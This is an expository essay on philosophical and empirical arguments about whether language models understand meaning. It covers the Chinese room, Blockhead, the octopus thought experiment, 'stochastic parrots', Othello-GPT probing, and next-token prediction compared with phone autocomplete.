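Spreading the work over a country removes most of the slowness of Searle's room. One person would need about 1,270 years to compute one token of a model with 8 billion parameters. The 1.4 billion people of China would need about half a minute, if they could share the steps evenly and lost no time passing numbers along. Dneprov's students, at the same pace, would complete about 1/2,000 of a token in their four hours. A brain is harder to imitate. It has roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells with about a thousand connections each, so every citizen would stand in for some 70 cells and keep a list of 70,000 phone numbers. At ten seconds a call, passing on one signal from one cell would take nearly three hours.

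The philosopher William Lycan objected in 1981 that Block's nation seems mindless because we watch the individual people and miss the large system they make up. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside the part of someone's brain that handles sensation, you would see molecules bouncing about. It might seem absurd that these events were anybody's experience, but they would be. David Cole made a similar point by imagining that each of his own nerve cells was conscious. Together they would produce a person who understood English, but the cells would find this implausible, especially if they themselves thought only in Chinese.

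Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), admitted that Lycan's example changes people's intuitions, and that intuitions about such creatures are too easy to manipulate to stand on their own. He preferred a version in which one person does the whole job, guided by a table of the mind's possible states, so that no crowd distracts anyone. But the table would have to be enormous. If a state is a pattern of nerve cells that are each either on or off, 10¹¹ cells have 2 to the power of 10¹¹ possible states, a number about 30 billion digits long. A psychological theory could group these into far fewer states, but a table with a separate column for every overall state of a human mind would still be enormous.

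### Blockhead, a table of every conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* argued mainly against a definition of intelligence derived from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block stated the definition in its strongest form, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The standard objections to defining mental states by behaviour didn't work against it. An actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, but it seems that nobody could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block set out to describe a machine that could reply sensibly to anything without being intelligent.

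Programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps in the way Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

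Philosophers later named this machine Blockhead. Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it produced would be one that a programmer had thought of. He compared it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block thought that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmer to copy, would be just as stupid, because it does nothing except search a list. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

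The list would have to be very long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an exchange of 100 words could go in

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

different ways. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. To get 10⁴⁰⁰ atoms, you would have to replace every atom in it with another whole universe, and then do the same thing three more times.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and Block's machine has to store only the sensible ones. Block also suggested ways to save space, such as limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say. None of these reductions brings the number down close to 10⁸⁰.

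| What the table covers | Calculation | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Any 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000¹⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| Any 100 words of Basic English | 850¹⁰⁰ | about 10²⁹³ |
| One reply to anything the judge says in 50 words | 10,000⁵⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 100 words, with only ten sensible choices for each | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| An hour of 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each | (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

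The last figure comes from Block, who raised the objection himself and replied that the machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute one. He also speculated that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. He thought a mixture of smaller tables and conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored human, but conceded that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

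Block's reply seems to work against the definition, but it doesn't work against a claim only about machines that could exist. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing by arguing that he needed it to be true only in the actual world that a machine which does well in the test can think, and the actual world has no room for the table.

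Others have questioned Block's account of the machine. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), attributed its lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. McDermott doubts that anyone can be sure it lacks intelligence. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, software could automatically convert it into a table of all its replies and their timing. The timing matters because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. No programmer would have thought of any of the replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with a mental state, we should credit the table with it too, since the table is the same program in an optimised form. This is hard to accept, because the conversion removes all the steps that made the original program look like a mind. But the argument shows that people's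 confidence about Blockhead depends partly on what they are told about how the table was filled in.

### The summation room

Nobody knows what a complete set of rules for conversation would look like, so it is hard to say what someone who memorised it would understand. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) therefore replaces Chinese with arithmetic. A person who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must use a book to produce the totals.

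One possible book, which Levesque calls Book A, is a pure lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and eventually reaches a page with the answer. Someone using Book A looks up totals without adding. But the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, so every atom in the observable universe would have to store 10¹²⁰ of them. A partial table would not help, because one with 10²⁰ entries, about the most Levesque thought anyone could build, would contain the answer to only one list in every 10¹⁸⁰.

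Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, and instructions for using it to add up the rightmost column, write down the last digit, carry the rest to the next column and continue to the left. Following Levesque's procedures takes 600 lookups in a table with 100 entries, whereas Book A takes one lookup in a table with 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque argues that a person who has learned Book B isn't faking and can add, even if they have never heard of addition.

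Someone using a memorised table is adding, however large the table, if they take a problem apart and combine the pieces by a method that would also work for longer lists. Levesque also considers a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. Someone who used it repeatedly to total a list of twenty numbers would still be adding, in an unusual number system with ten billion digits, but someone who used it once to find the sum of two numbers would only be looking up the answer. Any book for the summation room that could exist has to contain a method for adding, because there isn't enough matter to make a table covering every list.

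Levesque draws the same conclusion about Chinese. He argues that if nobody can fake the totals of twenty numbers, it is ludicrous to suppose that somebody could fake an unrestricted conversation, so a person who memorised a real rule book for Chinese would understand Chinese. The claim about faking is convincing, since a conversation has far too many possible turns for a table, but the inference to understanding is weaker. Being able to add only requires following the method. Levesque grants that a person who does this may not realise that the symbols stand for numbers, and Searle could say that this is his complaint about the man in the room.

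### Complexity and what a compact program must contain

If the list in the summation room grows by one number, Book A becomes ten billion times longer, while someone using Book B has to do 30 more lookups. Computer scientists call the first kind of growth exponential and the second polynomial. In polynomial growth, the work increases no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that this difference matters to philosophy in a way that smaller differences in speed or memory don't.

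Aaronson's own argument is about what machines can do. People usually decide within minutes that they are talking to a conscious being, so he generously assumes that they exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before deciding. A table with a reply for every possible conversation of that length wouldn't fit in the universe, but it would be finite, so in principle a program exists that passes the Turing test. Anyone who says that no computer could pass has to make a claim about resources, for example that every successful program would be about as wasteful as the table. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim and little hope of proving it. Language models are strong evidence against it because they can talk at length on almost any subject and run on existing computers.

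Aaronson also reports an argument other critics have made against Searle. They say a giant lookup table wouldn't understand its replies, but no such table could exist. To explain how a program small and fast enough to exist could converse equally well, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He calls this argument "extremely interesting" because, if right, it would mean that one system had a mind and another with identical behaviour didn't, purely because one was more efficient. He declines to say whether it is right.

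SE Gyges's blog post *Building the Chinese Room* begins with a table of replies to every message of 100 Chinese characters, which needs about 10⁴³⁰ entries. Gyges then tries to shrink the table by replacing entries with rules, such as what to do when a question refers to a person someone has already mentioned. Writing that rule requires knowing which words refer to people. Gyges concludes that the only way to make the table smaller is to put understanding into it.

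That goes too far. A short formula can replace a long table of tides, and nobody thinks the formula understands the sea. Compression shows that a program has captured regularities in its subject, which tells us a lot about how it works, but Searle and his critics disagree about whether capturing enough of them amounts to understanding. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes a more modest claim, that huge tables matter little to the philosophy of mind because they replace nearly all inference with memory.

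Block had already dealt with a version of the efficiency argument. In 1978 Dennett suggested to him that intelligence should mean replying sensibly without an exponential search. Block answered that this conceded his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also doubted that efficiency was enough for intelligence. He imagined a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. The work needn't grow exponentially as the conversation goes on, but Block thought the computer was arguably just calculating paths, not thinking. Functionalists would disagree, because such a calculation would reproduce everything that goes on in your brain, and Block acknowledged that his case was incomplete.

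### Are language models just big tables?

The largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes. A lookup table of that size could list a next token for every possible two-token text, of which there are about 6 × 10¹⁰ with the model's vocabulary. A table for three-token texts would have to be more than 40,000 times larger, and the model can take in 512,000 tokens at once. A table that stored only passages from the model's pretraining text would rarely have an exact match for a long message that someone has just written, because those 15 trillion tokens contain at most 15 trillion different 100-token passages, out of about 10⁵⁴⁰ possible ones. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but they must produce most of their replies by some means other than lookup.

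In a looser sense, every language model is a table. Given the same text, it computes essentially the same probabilities, so in principle someone could write down its response to every possible input. By that standard a person is a table too, since Aaronson's table lists what a particular person would say next at every point in every conversation.

Calling a model a table is also a poor reason to expect little of it. Block designed Blockhead never to fail a conversation. A table that someone could really build would do well on familiar questions and fail on nearly everything else, like the partial table in the summation room. If language models were such tables, they should fail in the same way, but their performance contradicts that prediction. No table of existing text could have contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in 2026, because nobody had written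 one.

Counting possible conversations doesn't show how good a model's methods are. Block's example of a shallow method was a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. A version of the program took only 200 lines of code, and it fooled people in short conversations although it understood nothing they said. A language model could contain a vast number of shallow rules like these alongside methods as general as column addition. To find out how much of its behaviour comes from each, researchers have to test the model on unfamiliar problems and examine what happens inside it.

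## The octopus and the stochastic parrot

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone, however much text it reads. They illustrated the argument with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people. A year later, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", and the phrase became much better known than the argument. The man in Searle's room gives perfect answers, but Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give answers that exposed its lack of understanding, so they were also making a claim about what such a system can do.

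### Two islanders and an eavesdropper

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded alone on separate islands. Earlier visitors have left telegraphs connected by an undersea cable, which A and B use to keep each other company. O, a brilliant octopus on the seabed, has found a way to tap the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies to A quite accurately. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

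Small talk goes well, because O has heard plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the catapult or suggest improvements. It might still reply "Cool idea, great job!", since B used to answer similar messages that way. A may be satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller only because A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to use them in self-defence. O has never come across anything like this. Bender and Koller expected A to discover the deception at this point, unless the bear caught A first.

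The argument depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Intents usually concern things outside language, as when someone says "It's cold in here" because they want the window shut. O observes only the expressions sent along the cable, never the intents behind them, so it has no pairs from which to learn the relation.

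Bender and Koller gave a parallel example from programming. Suppose a system is trained on every Java program on the internet, but not on what any program does with its inputs. It could learn what well-formed Java looks like and suggest a plausible next line. They thought it could not learn to run a program, because nothing in its training data connects the code with the results.

### What language models advised about the bear

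Bender and Koller also gave the bear emergency and some simple sums to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019. According to Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), most of the replies made no sense as advice about bears, and GPT-2 either got the sums wrong or didn't answer them. Bender and Koller took this as an illustration of a model that doesn't know what its sentences mean. They added that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

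That prediction failed almost at once. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper that July. The largest version of GPT-3, a pure language model, rarely got a three-digit subtraction wrong. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of Bender and Koller's prompts. It got the sums right and, with some extra prompting, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

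Michael was unimpressed by the bear advice because the system had roughly recalled what the National Park Service tells hikers rather than inventing a defence with the sticks to hand, and because it needed too much coaxing to be useful in an emergency. The coaxing is no longer necessary, since post-training trains chatbots to treat a question as a request for an answer. The objection about recall still stands, because a familiar emergency is a poor test of whether a system can deal with a new one.

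GPT-2's failures were weak evidence too. It had learned to continue web pages, and a page that begins with someone shouting about a bear is probably a story. Michael makes the same point with Allyson Ettinger's tests of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Given "A robin is not a ___", BERT's top suggestions were "robin" and "bird". These answers are weak evidence of ignorance about robins, because BERT's task was to guess a likely word, whether or not it made the sentence true.

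In the conference chat, Bender wrote that the octopus was meant to show what was missing from O's input, and that whether O could fool A wasn't really the point. But Koller agreed with a colleague's summary that some test will always distinguish a system that has learned only from form from one that understands meaning. He added that unrestricted conversation would "eventually" expose the first kind. This prediction is very hard to refute because it has no deadline, and a model that has passed every test so far might still fail the next one. The claim about arithmetic was much more useful because it named a task.

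### Fifty years of conversation

The octopus is far cleverer than any real one, but it has very little to learn from. Suppose that A and B each send 16,000 words a day, which is about as much as people say aloud in a day and a generous estimate for a telegraph. In fifty years, O would hear

2 people × 16,000 words × 365 days × 50 years = 584 million words

or roughly 780 million tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model learned from 15.1 trillion, about 19,000 times as many. At the islanders' rate, O would have to listen for nearly a million years. Even if we threw away two-thirds of the model's training text on the grounds that machines wrote some of it, the ratio would still be more than 6,000.

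The difference in variety probably matters more. Two people on small islands would mostly talk about the same few things, and O fails with the bear partly because nobody has ever mentioned one. Web text includes advice from park rangers, accounts by people who survived attacks and a great deal of fiction about bears, as well as descriptions of catapults and how they fail. A reader who pictures O listening to fifty years of small talk will underestimate what a system could work out from web text.

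Bender and Koller anticipated this objection and replied that the amount of text was irrelevant, however long the octopus listened. If the training data contains only expressions, more data adds expressions but no intents, just as a longer list of phone numbers doesn't show what anyone looks like. On their definition, this is right for any number of tokens.

They also argued that O couldn't keep up the pretence even with unlimited text, because people constantly have new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This part of the argument does depend on scale, but it overlooks that O might learn general methods from what it overheard and use them to answer new messages. Someone who can do column addition, for example, doesn't need to memorise totals. A definition of meaning can't settle whether text prediction produces such methods, but researchers can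 investigate it.

### Can text carry meaning by itself?

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill rejected the definition in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. People know what "justice" and "unicorn" mean, though nobody has ever pointed at either one. These relations affect what people write, so a model could recover many of them from text. On this view, O might learn a good deal about coconuts from how they relate to palms, shells and thirst.

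A supporter of Bender and Koller can answer that people who learn about unicorns already know horses and horns from experience, whereas O has no such experience to start from. Searle's man with the symbols raises a similar difficulty, because the same relations among symbols might fit a chess game or the stock market. More text helps a little, because a richer set of relations fits fewer subjects, though it may never fit only one.

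The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen asked a narrower question in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They drew on Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's view that a word's history can make it refer to something. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he meant elms, because he had learned the word from a community that used it for them. A model also learns its words from people, who produced its training text while talking about real things. Mandelkern and Linzen concluded that a model's words might refer for the same reason, if the model counts as belonging to the community in the right way.

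This seems a good answer to the charge that O's "coconut" can't be about coconuts. But it doesn't help A, because reference doesn't imply ability. Putnam could refer to elms and still be useless at finding one. The answer also doesn't give the model an intent.

Some scholars in the humanities question whether meaning requires intent. Startwords' *Mapping Latent Spaces* points out that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes, ruins and folktales, which often had no single author with a clear purpose. But this is meaning found by readers, and Bender and Koller had already said that A finds meaning in O's replies. The two sides use "meaning" in different senses. What a system has learned matters more than this dispute for predicting whether it will give good advice about bears.

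### The stochastic parrots paper

The best-known version of the claim comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether language models could be too big. It listed twelve recent models with between 66 million and 1.57 trillion parameters and warned about the effects of this growth. Training the models took a lot of money and energy, and the people who suffered most from the environmental damage were the least likely to benefit. Text from the internet overrepresented dominant viewpoints and contained abuse, and developers were collecting it faster than they could document it. The paper recommended weighing the financial cost and environmental damage before starting a project, and building only datasets small enough to document properly.

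"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned that people would trust language models' output too much. Readers habitually look for the meaning behind words, so they may assume that fluent text comes from someone who means it. The paper gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent, which made the mistake harder to notice.

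In this part of the argument, the paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means random but following probabilities, and the paper describes the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. When the paper came out, developers mostly used language models as parts of other systems, for example to choose the likeliest of several transcriptions of a recording. In an October 2024 interview (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*), Bender recalled that she and her co-authors had felt "on thin ice" in warning about machines that generate text for people to read.

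A parrot is an odd emblem for a paper about language models being too big, because parrots are small. A budgerigar named Puck holds the record for a bird's vocabulary, with 1,728 words. Most parrots learn far fewer. Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* mentions one, Chiku, whose entire repertoire was "Chiku bird". K2-Horizon's vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens is about 145 times the size of Puck's, although many tokens are only parts of words. A larger difference is that parrots mostly repeat phrases they have heard, while a model puts together sentences that nobody has written before.

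Bender regards this last objection as a misunderstanding. In the interview, she said that the randomness in "stochastic" already accounts for new sentences, and that the verb "to parrot" would have been a better basis for the metaphor than the noun, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex fits the metaphor particularly badly. Alex learned only about a hundred words but could use them to name the colour, shape or number of objects on a tray. By Bender and Koller's definition, Alex was better placed to learn meaning than a model trained on text from across the web, because he could connect the words to objects in front of him.

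### Looking for a board inside Othello-GPT

Bender and colleagues also held that the text a language model writes isn't based on any intention to communicate, picture of the world or idea of what the reader is thinking. The claim about intent is hard to test with experiments, but researchers have tested the claim about the world by looking inside models. They started with the board game Othello, a world small enough to describe completely.

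In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C5". In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The researchers never showed the model a board or told it the rules. Much like the octopus, it had only a record of what the players had done and the task of predicting what came next. They trained one version on tournament games and another on computer-generated games of random legal moves.

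To test whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. They trained these probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white.

| Version of Othello-GPT | Training games | Illegal moves predicted | Squares the probe got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 93.3% | about 25% |
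| Tournament games | about 140,000 | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20 million | 0.01% | 1.7% |

A probe might find information that the model never uses, so Li's team also altered the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed one square changed. They did this for 1,000 positions and compared the model's next-move predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce. The model was evidently using something like a board to predict moves.

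Memorization can't explain this. In another test, the team trained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded nearly a quarter of all possible games. When tested on those games, the model still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

The twenty million random games contain about 1.2 billion moves, only about one and a half times as many tokens as O would hear in fifty years, but that was enough for the model to learn a world of 64 squares. Training on the tournament games, with some eight million moves, produced a much less accurate representation of the board. Variety may explain more of this difference than quantity, since experts avoid most legal moves while random players try them all.

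Later work has both strengthened and qualified the result. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a much simpler probe could read the board with more than 99 percent accuracy if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black or white. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models and found similar boards in them. But a group of interpretability researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 concluded that it computed the board with many separate rules, each of which applied to a few squares in certain situations, rather than with a single procedure like the one a human player would describe.

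Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models had a consistent picture of the world or only one good enough for the usual questions. In 2024 they trained models on the turns that taxis take through Manhattan. The models gave valid directions nearly every time, but their answers implied a street map with impossible streets, some passing over others. Vafa told MIT News that closing one percent of the streets cut a model's accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. The Othello model trained on random games passed the team's tests, while the one trained on tournament games did not. In 2025 they trained a model that predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they trained it further to calculate the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

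Language is a much harder case than Othello because a list of moves completely determines the board, while a sentence about a bear leaves much about the bear unspecified. Even so, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) found something like a map in Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They used a simple probe on the names of tens of thousands of places to estimate each place's latitude and longitude. The estimates accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates for the largest version of the model, and slightly less for smaller ones.

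These results are strong evidence against the claim that text prediction produces no model of the world. But the models it produces can be patchy, and they sometimes fail when circumstances change, roughly as Bender and Koller expected of the octopus. They might add that the board is a board only to the researchers who interpret it, and that Othello-GPT has no intention of winning, but neither point would help anyone predict its next move.

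### From a warning to a verdict

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. In December 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u", days after the company released ChatGPT. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. By then people were using it to dismiss AI in general, including systems and abilities that didn't exist when the paper came out. The paper's critics often treated the whole paper as a claim that language models were useless, although most of its warnings concerned models that people would find useful enough to build and deploy.

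In the same interview, Bender called the phrase a description of systems that have no inner life, and said it becomes insulting only when someone applies it to people, as Altman did. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) goes further and denies that "AI" names any coherent set of technologies. In response to claims that language models can reason, she suggests that the systems model which words tend to follow which and that testers mistake the results for reasoning. She argues that a high benchmark score doesn't support a claim about a system's capabilities without a theory of how the system produces good answers.

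That is a reasonable demand of a benchmark, but some results don't depend on a human reader who might be too generous. Lean checks a proof as written, whereas A fills in what O probably meant by its reply about the catapult.

Bender has also said repeatedly that a language model's correct answers are correct by chance. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that she compared asking one a question with consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. If she means that predicting text doesn't aim at the truth, this describes pretraining fairly. It poorly describes post-training that rewards a model when its code passes tests, and it is plainly wrong about how often the answers are right, since GPT-3 didn't get 94 percent of its subtractions right by luck.

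### Parrots, flocks and agents

In 2026 several critics of AI began to argue among themselves about whether the phrase "stochastic parrot" still fitted AI agents, which write and run code, use other software and check the results over many steps. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) proposed picturing agents as a flock of parrots, each acting on what the others produce. He thought the shift to agents made the old problems worse, because errors could compound and it would be harder to say who was responsible for them.

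The proposal led to a public disagreement with Bender. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio recounts saying online that he was stepping back from the parrot frame for agents, partly because many people stop listening once they hear the phrase. Bender replied that the phrase's becoming such a shibboleth was "not unrelated to misogyny", and asked him to consider the privilege that allowed him to walk away from it. She also asked what he thought the systems could do that she and her co-authors had denied. Salvaggio answered that they sometimes produce the text, images or code that people ask for, and insisted that serious criticism had never depended on the systems being useless. By 2026 Margaret Mitchell, Bender's co-author on the paper, had written an essay saying that AI is not a stochastic parrot.

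Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject both the critics who use the parrot to dismiss language models and those who soften their criticism as the models improve. They think the important questions are what kind of work the systems do and who bears the burden, and they would still use the parrot to describe what people give up when they let the systems think for them. Cognitive Resonance likewise calls the parrot a nearly perfect description. It accepts that millions of people find the systems useful, but argues that this usefulness is the problem in schools, where students use them to avoid the effort that learning requires.

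It is also unclear whether the original argument applies to agents, because it covered only systems that learn from form. A model that runs a program and gets a crash as the result has learned something about what the program does, which is what the imaginary Java student lacked. Many models now also learn from images. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, doubts that such connections change anything about meaning. If a model looks up whether a train has left, it receives the answer as more text, much as Searle's man would receive a camera's output as more symbols. But even if access to the world adds nothing to what an agent's words mean, it can matter a great deal to what the agent can do. A model with a timetable, for example, can tell a passenger the right platform.

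The flock analogy also misstates scale. It includes the many parts that the single parrot left out, but starlings in a flock have no leader. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) notes that some agent systems have an orchestrator, software that assigns the work, so anyone trying to understand these systems should watch it too.

### Too little fear and too much trust

The parrot analogy lowers people's estimates of what AI can do, and therefore of the harm it could do. Few people would worry about a parrot with access to a company's computers. Someone who concludes from the phrase that a model can't find a software flaw or plan an attack is predicting capability from a claim about meaning, and the failed prediction about the octopus's arithmetic shows how wrong such predictions can be. A system doesn't need communicative intent to write working code, and harmful code does the same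 damage without it.

The same image makes people more careful in another way. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a parrot is more likely to check its references and less likely to confide in it as a friend. Bender and colleagues gave this warning when few people had read a page of machine-written text, and it has become more important as models have improved. Hardly anyone would rely on a system that was usually wrong, but users stop checking a model that is right nineteen times out of twenty, and then they miss its errors.

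## Autocomplete and next-token prediction

Calling a language model "autocomplete" makes much the same point as calling it a parrot, but it is closer to being literally true. A phone keyboard's predictor and a large model in pretraining both guess what comes next in a text. People often conclude from "it's just autocomplete" that a model can't reason, produce anything new or have goals, and so poses little risk. Whether any of this follows depends on what a model has to learn in order to predict text well, and on what else its developers train it to do.

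### How pretraining scores a guess

At every position in a training text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Over a text of T tokens, the average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

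where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Suppose the text contains "Seven plus eight is fifteen", and that each word is one token. A half-trained model might score like this:

| Text so far | What came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven plus | eight | 0.10 | 2.30 |
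| Seven plus eight | is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Seven plus eight is | fifteen | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The average loss is 1.54. The training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then repeats this on more text. By the same measure, the two versions of GPT-3 that differed so much at subtraction had average losses of about 1.97 and 1.73.

In the sentence "Seven plus eight is fifteen", no amount of training can make "eight" easy to predict, because any number could have followed "Seven plus". But a model that could add would give "fifteen" a probability close to 1. The loss doesn't specify how the model should arrive at that prediction. The model could memorise this sum, but most longer sums appear in its training data once at most, and it will predict those better if it has learned a method for adding.

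Predicting text well is harder than the word "autocomplete" suggests. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), language models have become much more accurate than people at guessing the next word. They remember more of what they have read, and more of the current passage, than people do. This makes them worse models of how people read, so the paper argues for weaker ones.

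A trained language model writes one token at a time, using the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities for its tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the passage they form has a probability of 0.01. Any distribution over passages can be expressed this way, so writing one token at a time does not by itself limit what a system can write. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares tokens to the moves of a chess game. Grandmasters also make one move at a time, but they think more than one move ahead.

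### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human judgments of which responses are better. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, as the K2-Horizon team did. The model writes several complete attempts at each problem, often with long working. A program checks each attempt, for example by running the code or comparing the final answer with the correct one, and gives it a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable.

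In its simplest form, the objective of this training is to maximise the probability that the model's answer is correct, averaged over all the questions (*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, 2025). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls that probability the pass rate for a question. If the pass rate is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1 percent pass rate on a problem therefore has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, and training can then build on that success.

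Pretraining penalises a model for departing from what somebody wrote, even if the writer was wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct results needs a way to recognise a good answer, but no written answer to imitate. The model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but training has raised the probability of tokens that led to correct results, so the probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a text from the internet would continue.

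### A phone keyboard and a large model

In 2018, Google engineers described a small neural network with 1.4 million parameters that they had trained to suggest the next word on the company's phone keyboard. The largest K2-Horizon model is a convenient comparison.

| | Phone keyboard, 2018 | K2-Horizon (largest model) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 million | 375 billion | about 270,000 |
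| Parameters used per token | 1.4 million | 23 billion | about 16,000 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 250,000 tokens | 25 |
| Storage | 1.4 megabytes | 758 gigabytes | about 540,000 |

The difference in context matters at least as much. A keyboard suggests words based on the message someone is typing. K2-Horizon can take in 512,000 tokens, roughly as much text as four novels, and use something from the first page to predict a word on the last.

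Calling a language model "autocomplete" brings to mind the rambling sentence produced by repeatedly tapping a keyboard's middle suggestion. But language models are thousands of times larger than the keyboard's predictor, which was never tested on whole answers. Correcting the comparison removes the main reason to assume that a language model's output must resemble the keyboard's, though it doesn't show that the model reasons.

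### The case for the phrase

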